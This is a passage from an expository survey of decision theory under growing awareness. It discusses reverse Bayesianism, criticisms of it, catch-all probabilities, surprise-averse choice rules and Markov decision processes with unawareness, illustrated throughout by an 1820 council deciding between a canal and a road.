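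Several experiments have found that the probabilities people assign to events depend on how the events are described, but unawareness is not always the reason. Ahn and Ergin cite an experiment by Fox and Clemen, who asked business students at Duke University about the salaries of recent graduates. The students' estimates for Harvard law graduates depended heavily on how finely the researchers divided the salary ranges. Their estimates for graduates of their own programme depended on this much less, as one would expect if the effect came from not knowing the subject well. But Fox and Rottenstreich found a similar effect when they asked people how likely it was that Sunday would be the hottest day of the coming week. The answers depended on whether people thought of the other six days separately or as a group, even though everyone already knew what those days were. Ahn and Ergin think that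 mentioning the days just makes them more prominent.

A change of mind after a contingency is mentioned is therefore weaker evidence of unawareness than it appears. The test is also hard to repeat, because nobody can make the council forget what it has read. An experimenter can show one person longer and longer lists of contingencies, but needs different people to test any other order.

The model limits how far a new description can change people's probabilities. The ratio between the probabilities of two events on the list stays the same however finely the list divides everything else. If a third report split "idle for some other reason" again to list a railway as one of the reasons, the probabilities of a busy canal and a canal left idle by stagnating trade would still be in the ratio 6 to 4.

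## Revising beliefs when a new possibility appears

Karni and Vierø build a theory of discovery around constant ratios like those in Ahn and Ergin's model. Under their rule, *reverse Bayesianism*, the old possibilities keep their probability ratios to one another when an agent becomes aware of new ones. If the council thought growth one and a half times as probable as stagnation before anyone mentioned railways, it should still think so afterwards.

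### Where the rule comes from

Karni and Vierø derive probabilities from preferences, as Savage did. Their agent has one ranking of acts before a discovery and another after it, and each ranking fits expected utility. Without further conditions, the agent's beliefs and tastes could change entirely after the discovery, so Karni and Vierø add axioms that connect the two rankings.

*Invariant risk preferences* applies to lotteries with known prizes and known chances. A council that prefers £100 for certain to an even chance of £250 must still prefer the £100 after hearing about railways.

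*Awareness consistency* applies when a discovery adds new states. If, in each new state, two acts have the same result, the agent must rank them as it did when it knew only the old states. The reasoning resembles that of the sure-thing principle.

We can derive the rule from two bets, with payoffs in units of utility:

| Bet | Trade grows | Trade stagnates | A railway comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 |
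| B | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Before the discovery, the table has only the first two columns of payoffs. Bet A is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and bet B is worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the council is indifferent. The discovery adds the last column, where neither bet pays anything, so the council must remain indifferent. Twice the new probability of growth therefore equals three times the new probability of stagnation, which keeps the ratio at 3 to 2. If the railway has probability *d*, the old states share what is left:

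- Trade grows: 0.6(1 − *d*)
- Trade stagnates: 0.4(1 − *d*)

The update is called "reverse" because conditioning undoes it. If the council later learned that no railway would come, it would divide both numbers by 1 − *d* and get back to 0.6 and 0.4. Karni and Vierø apply the same rule when a discovery makes a null state possible, so the probabilities of the other states all fall by the same proportion.

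Invariant risk preferences need not be a separate axiom. In *Reverse Bayesianism: A Generalization*, Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) credit the economists Dominiak and Tserenjigmid with showing that the other axioms already imply it. So anyone whose attitude to risk changes when they discover an unforeseen possibility must also violate at least one of the other axioms.

### Adding a possibility and splitting one

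Philosophers distinguish *expansion*, which adds a possibility that excludes the old ones, from *refinement*, which splits old possibilities into finer ones. Steele and Stefánsson illustrate both with a trip to the cinema in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*. You know tonight's film will be in French or German, and you assume it will be a thriller or a comedy. If you realize it could also be a drama, your list of possibilities expands. If you realize its language could be easy or difficult to follow, each old possibility splits in two.

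In Karni and Vierø's theory, a new consequence adds states, while a new act splits the existing ones. Suppose the council realizes that the town could build a railway itself. Each old state then divides according to what building one would lead to. Karni and Vierø's axiom of *projection consistency* keeps the agent's preferences the same for choices that depend only on the old distinctions, so the probabilities of the parts of "trade grows" must still add up to 0.6. In Ahn and Ergin's model, by contrast, mentioning further reasons for an idle canal raised the probability of an idle canal from 0.4 to 7/13, or about 0.54.

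When the council discovers that it could build a railway, it therefore still values the canal at 3.6 and the road at 2. It has a third option to evaluate, but no new reason to doubt the canal. This is reasonable if only this town could build a railway. But a neighbouring town could build one too, and to allow for that, the council also has to reconsider the canal's possible outcomes.

### How much probability the new possibility gets

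The theory doesn't determine *d*. With the proportional split, the road is better once *d* exceeds about 0.118, so two councils that both follow the rule could make opposite choices.

Karni and Vierø argue that this is less serious than it looks. Bayes's rule doesn't determine the probabilities a person starts with either, and Savage derives those from the person's preferences. In the same way, an observer could derive *d* from the council's preferences once the council knows about railways. The comparison is fair, but it helps the observer more than the council. The council could look for records of trade in similar towns to support its 0.6, but in 1820 it would find very little to support a figure for *d*.

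*Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) fills part of the gap. Suppose the council discovers a new consequence, that people might abandon whatever the town builds. They might abandon the canal, the road or both, and reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine how to divide the new probability among these three cases.

Chakravarty and colleagues assume that the agent also learns from the discovery how likely each act is to have the new consequence. They add *act independence*, the assumption that the results of different acts are statistically independent. If the chance of abandonment is 0.2 for the canal and 0.1 for the road, the chance that people would abandon both is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and the other probabilities follow. The last column is based on a different assumption, that only a railway could make people abandon either route, and that it would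 never make them abandon the road without also abandoning the canal.

| What people would abandon | With act independence | If a railway is the only threat |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| The canal only | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| The road only | 0.08 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.72 | 0.80 |

In the bottom row, growth and stagnation keep their old probability ratio of 3 to 2. With act independence, their probabilities are 0.432 and 0.288.

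So act independence distributes the new probability but doesn't supply the 0.2 and the 0.1. It is also a strong assumption. Chakravarty and colleagues think it fits some pairs of acts, such as fracking, which may contaminate groundwater, and importing liquefied gas, which may cause a fire. It doesn't fit sharing needles and having unprotected sex, because the risk of HIV from both depends on how common the virus is. The canal and the road are more like the second pair, since one railway could take traffic from both. Without independence, the agent also needs to know how the acts' results are correlated.

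The probabilities of the new possibility have to come from another source. In Chakravarty and colleagues' work on accident law, a court that announces a new standard of care lets people learn the probabilities of a harm they hadn't known about, but no such authority existed for railways in 1820.

### When the new possibility bears on the old ones

Even if the council had a figure for *d*, it might be wrong to keep the old ratios. Steele and Stefánsson describe someone who sees their partner enter their best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. The person concludes that the two are having an affair, not just warm friends. Then somebody suggests that the pair might be planning a surprise birthday party.

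Suppose the person had given the affair a probability of 0.8 and warm friendship 0.2, and now gives planning a party 0.5. If the two old explanations keep their old ratio, they get 0.4 and 0.1. But people who plan a party together are also warm friends, so warm friendship now has a total probability of 0.6, compared with 0.4 for the affair. The ranking has reversed, and this doesn't seem irrational.

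The example does not contradict Karni and Vierø's theorem, because the theorem applies to complete states. "Warm friends planning a party" is a different state from "warm friends with no party in mind", and among the states without a party, the affair is still four times as probable as friendship. Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule may be defensible for complete states, but they object to requiring it for all incompatible propositions, such as "they are having an affair" and "they are warm friends".

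Steele and Stefánsson also consider a weaker principle, *Awareness Rigidity*, which requires the old probabilities to stay the same only on the supposition that one of the old possibilities is true. The party example satisfies this principle. They leave open whether it can fail when a discovery adds a possibility, but argue that it does fail when a discovery splits an existing one.

In their example, you are deciding whether to see the film, and you realize for the first time that its language could be easy or difficult. You think the cinema's owner is simple-minded and would choose something easy, and you associate easy language with thrillers. Suppose you had thought a thriller and a comedy equally likely. You now give easy language a probability of 0.8, and think that a thriller has a 0.7 chance if the language is easy and a 0.2 chance if it is difficult. The probability of a thriller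 becomes:

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6

Because the old possibilities already covered every case, supposing that one of them is true changes nothing, so Awareness Rigidity would keep the probability of the thriller at 0.5.

A defender of the rule could reply that you had been careless, since you already knew about the owner. Steele and Stefánsson answer that you lacked a necessary link, the idea that language is one way films differ in difficulty. Their answer seems right, because if every conclusion reached with a new concept counted as correcting an earlier mistake, a theory of awareness growth would have almost nothing left to explain.

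Their example from the history of science is less convincing. Nineteenth-century physicists had not thought of special relativity, which later changed their opinions about the speed of light. But those opinions changed after physicists had accepted the theory, partly on the basis of evidence, so the example mixes awareness with ordinary learning.

### Which ratio to keep

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, raises a deeper problem with a pair of examples. You are staying with Bob, who rents a room in his landlord's flat, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think the singer is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant.

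In the other example, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You believe the tails side always shows a lion. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead.

The natural responses look like this, if we give the new possibility a probability of 0.2 in both cases:

| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The landlord is singing | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Bob is singing | 0.5 | 0.4 |
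| Another tenant is singing | not listed | 0.2 |
| The coin lands heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The coin lands tails, with a lion | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| The coin lands tails, with Stonehenge | not listed | 0.2 |

In the flat, the landlord and Bob stay equally likely, and the probability that the singer is "a tenant" rises to 0.6. With the coin, heads and tails stay equally likely, and the lion becomes less likely than heads. Yet the two examples have the same structure. Before the discovery, "a tenant" and "Bob" had the same probability, and so did "tails" and "lion". If we kept every old ratio, "a tenant" and "Bob" would stay equally likely, so the other tenant would get a probability of zero.

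Steele and Stefánsson had proposed applying the rule only to pairs of propositions for which the new possibility is irrelevant as evidence. Mahtani shows that their definition of irrelevance gives the right answer in the flat example but the wrong one in the coin example. Heads and the lion both exclude Stonehenge, so the restricted rule keeps their probabilities equal, and heads falls below one half once Stonehenge is given some probability. Mahtani doubts that any formal restriction could handle both examples.

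The council faces the same problem. Before it heard of railways, it gave "trade grows" and "the canal is busy" a probability of 0.6 each, because it knew of no way for trade to grow without filling the canal. Suppose it now gives a probability of 0.1 to the case where trade grows but goes by rail, which makes the canal worth −10. It can either treat the railway like the extra tenant and keep the probabilities of a busy canal and stagnating trade in the ratio 3 to 2, or treat it like Stonehenge and keep the probability of growth at 0.6.

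| Treatment | Canal busy | Trade stagnates | Trade goes by rail | Canal's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the tenant | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.1 | 2.24 |
| Like the coin | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.1 | 1.60 |

The road is worth 2, so the council should dig in the first case and improve the road in the second. Even agreeing on *d* would not settle the choice.

The source of the old probabilities offers some guidance on how to revise them. We trust one half for heads because we know the coin is fair, whatever picture is on the other side. If the council got its 0.6 by counting towns in which trade grew, the coin is the better model, because the figure is about trade and news of another way to carry goods is no reason to lower it. If the council counted towns with busy canals, the tenant is the better model. But a table of probabilities doesn't record where they came from, so a rule that uses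 only the table will revise the 0.6 the same way in both cases.

Mahtani looks for the missing information in the agent's mind. If you discover that another tenant is in the shower, you will be mildly surprised if this is your first visit and the building looks communal, but astonished if you have stayed in the cosy flat many times. Mahtani argues that you must have had some attitude to the possibility before it occurred to you, because otherwise nothing would explain the difference. Such attitudes could also explain which ratios you keep. Mahtani only sketches how this would work and sets aside radically new concepts, so the account would suit a councillor who had seen wagons on rails at a colliery better than one who had never imagined anything of the kind.

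### Defences of the rule

The philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn defend the rule for rival scientific theories, which exclude one another. They want a scientist who thinks of a further theory to keep the new probabilities consistent with the old ones wherever both apply. The rule is most plausible here, because the mere existence of a third rival is usually no reason to prefer one of the first two.

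Richard Bradley defends it more generally. For cases of splitting, he writes that "the mere fact" of having used too coarse a description is no reason to change one's attitude to the coarse possibilities. Someone who gives cold, cloudy weather a probability of 0.2, and then thinks of humidity, should divide the 0.2 between humid and dry. The word "mere" leaves room for other reasons to change a probability. In the cinema example, a defender can say that your opinion about the owner changes the probability of a thriller, and that the new distinction alone would not.

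On this view, awareness first grows while the ratios hold, and in a second step the person learns something and the ratios change. Steele and Stefánsson reply that the second step would be an odd kind of learning, since it happens spontaneously and without evidence. The two-step view also makes the rule very hard to refute, because a defender can attribute any change in the ratios to the second step.

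Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, instead divides the process into two stages, in which the person first revises what they are aware of and then extends their beliefs to the new possibilities. Roussos takes Mahtani's examples to show that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule for the second. The canal example supports this, because the council has to decide how railways relate to trade before it can assign any probabilities. But the flat and coin examples have the same logical structure even after the discovery, since another tenant is a kind of tenant and Stonehenge is a kind of tails. A theory of the first stage would therefore have to cover more than which possibilities include which.

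de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that ordinary Bayesianism can handle awareness growth without amendment. On this account all awareness growth is refinement, an increase in a person's ability to tell possibilities apart. Even the railway would then split something that was already in the council's space of possibilities, if only under a heading like "something else". The old ratios need no special rule, but the council would need a probability for "something else" before it knew what that included.

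An agent that doubts its old probabilities may also break the rule. In *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (2025), Schipper considers an agent who has several candidate sets of probabilities and acts on the one it trusts most. Suppose the council gives 0.9 of its confidence to the view that growth has a probability of 0.6, and 0.1 to the view that it has a probability of 0.3. It acts on the first view. After it hears of railways, there may be ten equally credible ways to extend the first view, each with 0.09 of its confidence, and only one way to extend the second, with 0.1. The council now acts on the extension of the second view. To an observer it seems to have abandoned its old ratios, even though each extension keeps the ratios of the view it extends.

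This result depends on the council acting on a single view. If it averaged over all the views, dividing the favoured one into ten versions would not reduce its influence. But Schipper's general point doesn't depend on the arithmetic, because someone who has just found that their list was defective has a reason to ask whether the probabilities based on it were any good. Schipper thinks the rule suits modest discoveries better than transformative ones, and expects it to be very useful in economic models of contracts and information.

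### Discoveries that rule out old states

In Karni and Vierø's original theory, every state the agent thought possible before discovering a new consequence stays possible afterwards. But some discoveries refute old beliefs as well as adding new possibilities. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø give the example of an injured athlete considering a painkiller. He believes he will certainly miss next month's race without the painkiller and has an even chance of running if he takes it. Either way, he expects to compete next year.

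He then discovers that the drug is highly addictive. If he takes it, he will certainly miss next month's race and may never compete again. The discovery adds one state, in which the drug ends his career, and eliminates another, in which the drug gets him to the race.

Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø weaken awareness consistency so that the agent keeps the probability ratios only among states that were possible both before and after. In the athlete's case, the only such state is the one in which he competes next year whatever he does. A single state has no ratio to preserve, so the rule doesn't limit the probability he assigns to the drug ending his career. He can still decide, because abstaining guarantees that he will compete next year and the drug can only make things worse. The council could decide in the same way if it found that the canal could never do better than the road.

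Tada (2026), in *Partially Endogenous State Space Expansion Model of Growing Awareness*, asks what makes people revise their list of states. The model has no probabilities. People have a *framework*, which includes the technology, institutions and values of their time and determines which states they can describe and which actions they can take. They use it to predict a single outcome for any action they take. They keep the framework if the prediction is right, but if it is wrong, they adopt a more advanced framework that accounts for what happened.

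Tada's main example is cholera. People who believed it spread through the air expected workers in badly infected areas to catch it. The physician John Snow observed in the 1850s that this did not always happen, which gave people a reason to look for another explanation. Robert Koch identified the bacterium that causes cholera in 1883.

Tada proves that if the numbers of states, actions and frameworks are finite, the revisions eventually stop. The proof assumes that any more advanced framework makes correct predictions wherever the current one fails, so each of the finitely many combinations of state and action can cause at most one surprise. The assumption is very strong. A framework that people adopted because of cholera would also have to correct every other mistake the old one led to, including mistakes about canals, though it could introduce new ones.

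People can stop revising their beliefs without having found the truth, because they may never have encountered the cases where their framework fails. Tada applies this to Kodak, which built a digital camera in 1975 and went bankrupt in 2012. In Tada's account, the company saw digital photography as a low-quality niche, and its results did not contradict this view until it was too late to adapt.

Tada criticizes reverse Bayesianism for preserving ratios even when a discovery shows that some old states are impossible. As the athlete example shows, the revised rule answers much of this criticism by letting the probability of such states drop to zero. Tada's model adds a reason for the change, but only after the agent's own predictions have failed. A council that waited for that failure before revising its ideas would not learn about railways until it had spent the loan and its canal was empty.

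### Experiments

*Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2024) tests whether people keep the old ratios. A 2021 version of the paper describes two preregistered experiments.

In the first experiment, participants watched 20 draws with replacement from an urn. The urn held 24 balls worth 80 tokens each and 36 worth 190 each, at €0.05 per token, but participants did not know these numbers. They estimated the probability of each prize and named the lowest price at which they would sell a gamble on the urn. The experimenters then revealed a second urn, added its contents to the first and asked for new estimates and prices. The new prize was high for some participants and low for others. The experimenters had warned one group that new prizes might appear but had not warned another.

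Becker and colleagues found no systematic departure from reverse Bayesianism. Before the surprise, participants on average gave no probability to prizes they had not seen, even if they had received the warning. After the surprise, those who had received the warning began to allow for further unknown prizes. They also valued the gambles more highly throughout than participants without the warning did, which Becker and colleagues interpret as hope about the unknown outweighing fear.

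In the second experiment, participants drew marbles one at a time without knowing which colours were possible. They again tended to keep the old ratios when a new colour appeared, although they made well-known errors in ordinary Bayesian updating. After 30 draws, about a third still expected an unseen colour.

These results support the rule in a case where hardly anyone disputes it. Adding balls with a new prize leaves the old balls in the urn, so the other two prizes stay in the ratio 24 to 36, and anyone who changed that ratio would be mistaken about the urn. In all the critics' examples, by contrast, the new possibility is relevant to the old ones.

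In the final version of the paper, when participants knew that the whole situation might have changed, which Becker and colleagues call a *regime change*, they eventually replaced their old view of the probabilities with a completely different one. This is closer to the disputed cases, since the arrival of railways seems more like a regime change than like a few extra balls.

Other experiments have tested the assumption that attitudes to risk stay the same. This assumption matters for measuring beliefs as well as for the theory, because people who become more cautious after a surprise may choose different bets even though their probabilities have kept the old ratios.

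Friederike Mengel, Elias Tsakas and Alexander Vostroknutov found that attitudes to risk can change. Their participants chose between a sure amount and a lottery 32 times, and the last 16 rounds were the same for everyone. Those who had begun with incomplete knowledge of the possible outcomes later chose high-variance lotteries less often than the others. In a 2017 experiment, however, Ma and Schipper could not reject the assumption that risk preferences stay constant. Schipper notes that their participants became aware only of additional outcomes in some lotteries, not of anything that might transform how they saw the world.

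## Deciding while knowing that the list is incomplete

The old councillor suspects that the council's list leaves something out. The simplest way to act on that suspicion is to add a column headed "something not listed" to the table. This *catch-all* makes the list complete by definition. The idea comes from the philosophy of science, and people now also use it in arguments about how to do the most good.

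### One column for everything else

In 1970 the physicist and philosopher Abner Shimony suggested adding a catch-all to the list of rival scientific theories, in case the true theory is one nobody has proposed. Wenmackers and Romeijn, who defend constant probability ratios between rival theories, developed this suggestion into *open-minded Bayesianism*. They represent the catch-all by a set of probability assignments instead of one number. When a scientist proposes a new theory, Wenmackers and Romeijn split the old catch-all into that theory and a smaller catch-all.

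They have a good reason to avoid a single number. Suppose the council gives growth a probability of 0.54, stagnation 0.36 and the catch-all 0.1. Takings at the town market then rise. This has a probability of 0.8 if trade is growing and 0.4 if it is stagnating, so growth is now three times as probable as stagnation. But the council can't calculate a new probability for the catch-all, because it has no way to work out how probable higher takings are given "something not listed". Depending on that figure, the new probability could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.15.

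The council could instead count how often surprises have happened. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, mention a rule by the mathematician Augustus De Morgan for sampling when new kinds of thing may turn up. After *N* observations of *t* known kinds, the probability that the next observation is of a new kind is:

1 / (*N* + *t* + 1)

If the council has records of 30 transport projects with 3 kinds of result, the rule gives 1/34, or about 0.03. If those projects had produced 20 kinds of result, it would give only 1/51, although most people would take so much variety as a sign that more kinds were to come. The rule also assumes that the order of the observations doesn't matter, which is hard to believe in 1820, when engineers were changing what was possible.

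*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes a method that in theory needs no catch-all. It starts with a class of hypotheses wide enough to contain every reasonable one, and gives each a probability of 2 to the power of −*K*, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that expresses it. A hypothesis that needs ten more bits than another starts out about a thousand times less probable. Someone who thinks of a new hypothesis gives it this starting probability and then applies all the old evidence to it. Hypotheses tailored to the data need long programs, so they start with low probabilities. But no general method can calculate *K*, and the council could apply the formula to railways only after somebody had described one.

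Even if the catch-all had a well-founded probability, two cells in the table would still be empty. Neither project has a definite consequence in the catch-all column, because each project's value there depends on what the unlisted thing turns out to be.

### A utility for unknown consequences

Karni and Vierø fill the empty cells by adding the catch-all, "none of the above", to the list of consequences. They then build the states as before, by assigning a consequence to every act. With two acts and two listed consequences, there are now 3² = 9 states. Four are the old states, and in the other five the canal, the road or both lead to something unlisted. The council can now consider one project more likely than the other to bring a surprise, which it could not express with a single extra column.

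The agent still maximizes expected utility, but with one extra number, *u*, for the utility of an unknown consequence. Suppose the council thinks the canal has a 0.2 probability of leading to something unlisted and the road has a 0.05 probability. If nothing unlisted happens, they are worth 3.6 and 2 as before. Their expected utilities are:

- Canal: 0.8 × 3.6 + 0.2*u* = 2.88 + 0.2*u*
- Road: 0.95 × 2 + 0.05*u* = 1.9 + 0.05*u*

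The canal is better than the road only if *u* is above about −6.5. The worst result on the council's list, a debt and an idle canal, is worth −6. So the council should improve the road if it expects an unlisted result to be more than about 0.5 worse than that.

*u* matters here only because the canal is more likely to have an unlisted result. If both projects had a 0.2 probability of one, *u* would add the same amount to each and the canal would stay ahead by 1.28.

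Karni and Vierø want to derive both new numbers from choices, as Savage did with ordinary probabilities and utilities. They allow only bets that somebody could settle afterwards. A bet can therefore promise an unlisted consequence only in states where one occurs, because nobody can deliver one if everything that happens is on the list. For the same reason, they think "none of the above" would not work as an ordinary prize in the standard theory, because people would have to imagine receiving it for certain in every state.

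To find the probability, an observer could offer the council £100 if the canal's result is on its list, or a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning £100. A council that is indifferent when the chance is 0.8 gives an unlisted result a probability of 0.2. To find *u*, the observer asks about choices that take effect only if something unlisted turns up. Suppose the council is then indifferent between these two options:

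- the worst listed result for certain
- a gamble with a 0.2 chance of the best listed result and a 0.8 chance of the unlisted one

The gamble must then be worth −6, so 0.2 × 10 + 0.8*u* = −6, which gives *u* = −10.

Karni and Vierø also describe choices that would show that someone expects outcomes missing from their list. For example, a patient may bet that a new drug is more likely to succeed than an old one, yet take the old one. A patient who considered only success and failure should take the drug they bet on, so this patient seems to fear side effects that nobody has described.

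### What could justify a value for *u*?

As with the railway's probability, the council's choices can reveal the value it already gives to the unknown, but not the value it should give. Karni and Vierø treat *u* as an attitude, high for people who find the unknown exciting and low for people who fear it. On this reading, two councils with the same evidence could make opposite choices because one fears the unknown more, and neither would be mistaken.

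The council might instead treat *u* as an estimate of how good unlisted results are on average. Evidence about how past surprises turned out for other towns would then be relevant. But Karni and Vierø assume that *u* is the same whichever act leads to the unknown. This is awkward when a surprise, such as the railway, may be bad for one act and harmless for another. If *u* is −10 for the canal and 2 for the road, the canal is worth 0.88 and the road 2, so the council would choose the road. If the council used −4 for both, halfway between the two values, the canal would be worth 2.08 and the road 1.7, so it would choose the canal.

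The council could give the two projects different values if it had some idea of what was missing, for instance that most new ways of moving goods would take traffic from a canal. But then it could add "the canal stands idle because of some new invention" to its list, with its own utility. That leaves *u* to cover only the surprises about which the council has no such idea, so the better its reasons for a particular value, the fewer surprises *u* covers.

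### After a discovery, and over many periods

When an unlisted consequence turns up, the agent adds it to the list and keeps a "none of the above" entry for whatever is still missing. Karni and Vierø apply reverse Bayesianism separately to the states that the agent could already describe in full and to those that it couldn't. They leave open how the total probability of further surprises changes. It could fall, as when explorers mapped an unknown region of the Earth and left less to be found, or rise, as when the discovery of atoms suggested that there was more to learn than people had thought.

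This affects where the new possibility gets its probability. Suppose the council gives 0.8 to the states it can describe and 0.2 to a catch-all for the rest, and then gives 0.1 to a newly discovered state. If it still gives further surprises 0.2, the probability of the old states must fall to 0.7. If it now gives further surprises 0.1, the old states can stay at 0.8, as they would if the council had split the catch-all.

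*An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2017) extends the theory to many periods, which a thirty-year loan requires. This is difficult because each discovery adds consequences that later acts might have, so the number of possible histories grows very quickly. With two acts and one known consequence, there are 4 possible histories after one period, 38 after two and 618 after three. Without discoveries, a model that starts with 4 histories after one period would have 16 after two and 64 after three.

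Vierø keeps this manageable with an axiom for "preventing the agent's head from exploding". The agent treats all unknown consequences alike, whenever they might appear, and gives them all the same utility. Today's value of a plan is then:

V(now) = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> P(*s*) × [U(result in *s*) + *β*V(next period, given *s*)]

Here *s* is what might happen in the next period, and *β* is a discount factor for later results. When the agent estimates next period's value, it treats anything it may discover before then as still unknown. After a discovery, the agent may change its plan, but it will still think the old plan was right given what it knew at the time.

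With this simplification, Vierø's axioms imply that each discovery makes the agent expect fewer discoveries later, which rules out cases like the atom. The first railway, too, should probably have made a council expect more inventions. The set of acts is also fixed, so the agent can prepare for new results of digging a canal but not for the chance to build something else.

### Learning to expect surprises

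Simon Grant and John Quiggin doubt that people can put a probability on surprises. In earlier work, which Vierø summarizes, they argue that people can still learn from experience that their picture of the world is incomplete, and that some kinds of action lead to surprises more often than others. The old councillor may have noticed that towns that took on long loans were often surprised, while towns that mended their roads rarely were. People who have learned this can use a rule of thumb to exclude the kinds of action that often lead to surprises, then apply ordinary decision theory to the rest.

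Grant and Quiggin (2014), in *A preference model for choice subject to surprise*, give a formal version of this procedure. They add two unforeseen consequences to the list, one better than everything on it and one worse. The agent first sorts the acts into three groups:

- Acts that might bring a bad surprise rank lowest, even if they might also bring a good one.
- Acts that bring no unforeseen consequences rank in the middle.
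- Acts that might bring a good surprise and no bad one rank highest.

Within each group, the agent compares acts by replacing the unforeseen consequences with the best or worst listed ones.

Grant and Quiggin use the model to defend the *precautionary principle*, which advises against activities that threaten health or the environment even when science has not fully established the danger. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that strong versions of the principle forbid everything, because every option, including regulation, carries some threat. Grant and Quiggin's strong version requires the agent to choose an option free of surprises if there is one, but allows ordinary risks that the agent understands. Their weaker version also allows surprises, as long as they can't lead to a result worse than the worst one on the list. A loan contract that limited the town's losses might let the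 canal pass the weaker test. They recommend these rules only for areas where surprises tend to be bad, and give scientific research as an example of an area where surprises tend to be good.

The model needs no probability for surprises, but its ranking depends far too much on how acts are sorted. An act in the lowest group ranks below getting the worst listed result for certain. If the canal might bring an unforeseen disaster and the road might not, the council would rather accept a sure debt and an idle canal than dig. If the road might bring one too, both projects fall into the lowest group, and it no longer matters that surprises seem more likely with the canal. With *u*, the council can at least weigh a small chance of a surprise against a large expected benefit.

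Grant and Quiggin also describe a paradox that threatens every theory in this area. Once people take a possibility into account, it is no longer unconsidered, so it seems that nobody can take unconsidered possibilities into account. The old councillor's position seems to answer the paradox, because suspecting that something is missing does not require thinking of railways. The councillor can base a rule about long loans on that suspicion alone, but can't use the suspicion to tell which of two long loans a railway would ruin.

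The council would also struggle to find the best balance between the risk of surprises and the effort of looking for more possibilities. Grant and Quiggin point out that choosing this balance is another decision, which again raises the question of how long to keep thinking, and that the council can't judge what further thought would be worth without doing some of it. They conclude that any procedure a limited agent can follow will look imperfect to an observer who knows everything, and that at best it will suit the environment where people use it.

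### Searching for missing options

Computer scientists have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which an agent can search for new options and has a very long time to benefit from them. In a *Markov decision process* (MDP), an agent moves between situations by taking actions, and each action brings a reward and determines the probabilities of where the agent goes next. (These situations are usually called "states", but they are where the agent is now, not complete descriptions of the world.) *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014) adds an action called *explore*, whose only effect is to give the agent a chance of discovering an action it hadn't known about.

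Whether the search succeeds depends on how the chance of a discovery changes after repeated failures. Someone feeling for the power button on a new phone gets closer with every failure, because there are fewer places left to try. A mathematician looking for a proof has more reason to doubt that one exists as the failures add up. Suppose exactly one action is missing. The table gives the probability that the agent still hasn't found it, for three ways in which the chance of success on search number *t* might behave:

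| Searches so far | Chance is 1/(*t* + 1)² | Chance is 1/(*t* + 1) | Chance is always 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.545 | 0.091 | 0.904 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.010 | 0.366 |
| 1,000 | 0.5005 | 0.001 | 0.00004 |

In the first case the agent has a better than even chance of never finding the action, however long it searches. Halpern and colleagues prove that an agent can learn to act almost as well as possible if the chances of success on successive searches add up to infinity. If they add up to a finite number, and no single search is certain to succeed, no method can guarantee this, even if the agent knows that one action is missing and exactly how valuable it is. In the first case the sum is only about 0.64.

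A sum that grows without limit may still grow too slowly to be useful. If it grows like the logarithm of the number of searches, the time needed is manageable, but if it grows like the logarithm of that logarithm, the time is exponential. Random search through a finite set of possible actions is fast enough because it gives a constant chance of success. Halpern and colleagues give learning to fly a helicopter as an example. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020) extends the approach to robots whose movements vary continuously. Relatively few of these robots' possible actions are interesting, and the paper studies when brute-force search is enough.

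Halpern and colleagues assume that the agent knows the chances of discovery from the start, rather than learning them from experience. This is the same as the catch-all's first gap. A council that doesn't know whether another year of enquiry has a 1% chance of turning up a better idea, or a much smaller and shrinking one, can't use the condition to decide whether to go on looking. The theorem also concerns average reward over a very long time, in which the reward lost while searching becomes negligible. But the council will build only once, and it has no canal while it searches.

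Halpern and colleagues thought that unknown situations were less troublesome than unknown actions, because an agent that reaches a new situation can try the actions it already has. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, study this case. Their agent gives a newly found situation the average value of the situations it already knows, and then revises that value with experience. They measure the agent's performance by its *regret*, the total reward it loses compared with the best possible policy. Over *T* rounds of *H* steps each, with *S* situations and *A* actions, the regret is, apart from logarithmic factors, at most of the order of:

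√(*H*³*SAT*) + *H*⁴*SA* + *H*²*S*√*T*

The last term is the extra loss from starting with an incomplete list. For large *T*, the bound grows with the square root of *T*, so the bound on the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. It falls to about a tenth when there are a hundred times as many rounds.

Zhu and colleagues rely on strong assumptions to prove this. One, which they call the *homeland condition*, is that unknown situations are very probably no better than the average known one. They also assume that any action might lead to any situation, so that with high probability the agent meets them all within the first √*T* rounds, or 100 rounds out of 10,000. Each round begins from the same starting point, so no surprise can do permanent damage. Using the average is a reasonable way to choose a first value for the unknown if the agent can easily correct it later, but a town that has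 taken out a thirty-year loan can't go back and decide again.

An agent may also know all the relevant actions but misunderstand what they do. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) models agents who are uncertain which causal model of the world is true and may not have considered the right one. People discover some mistakes by acting on them. In one example, a governor in colonial India pays a bounty for dead cobras, people start breeding cobras to collect it, and the governor learns from the growing number of snakes that the plan was a mistake. Other mistakes can last for ever, as when an imaginary tribe performs a ritual before dawn because it believes the sun would not rise otherwise, and every sunrise seems to confirm the belief.

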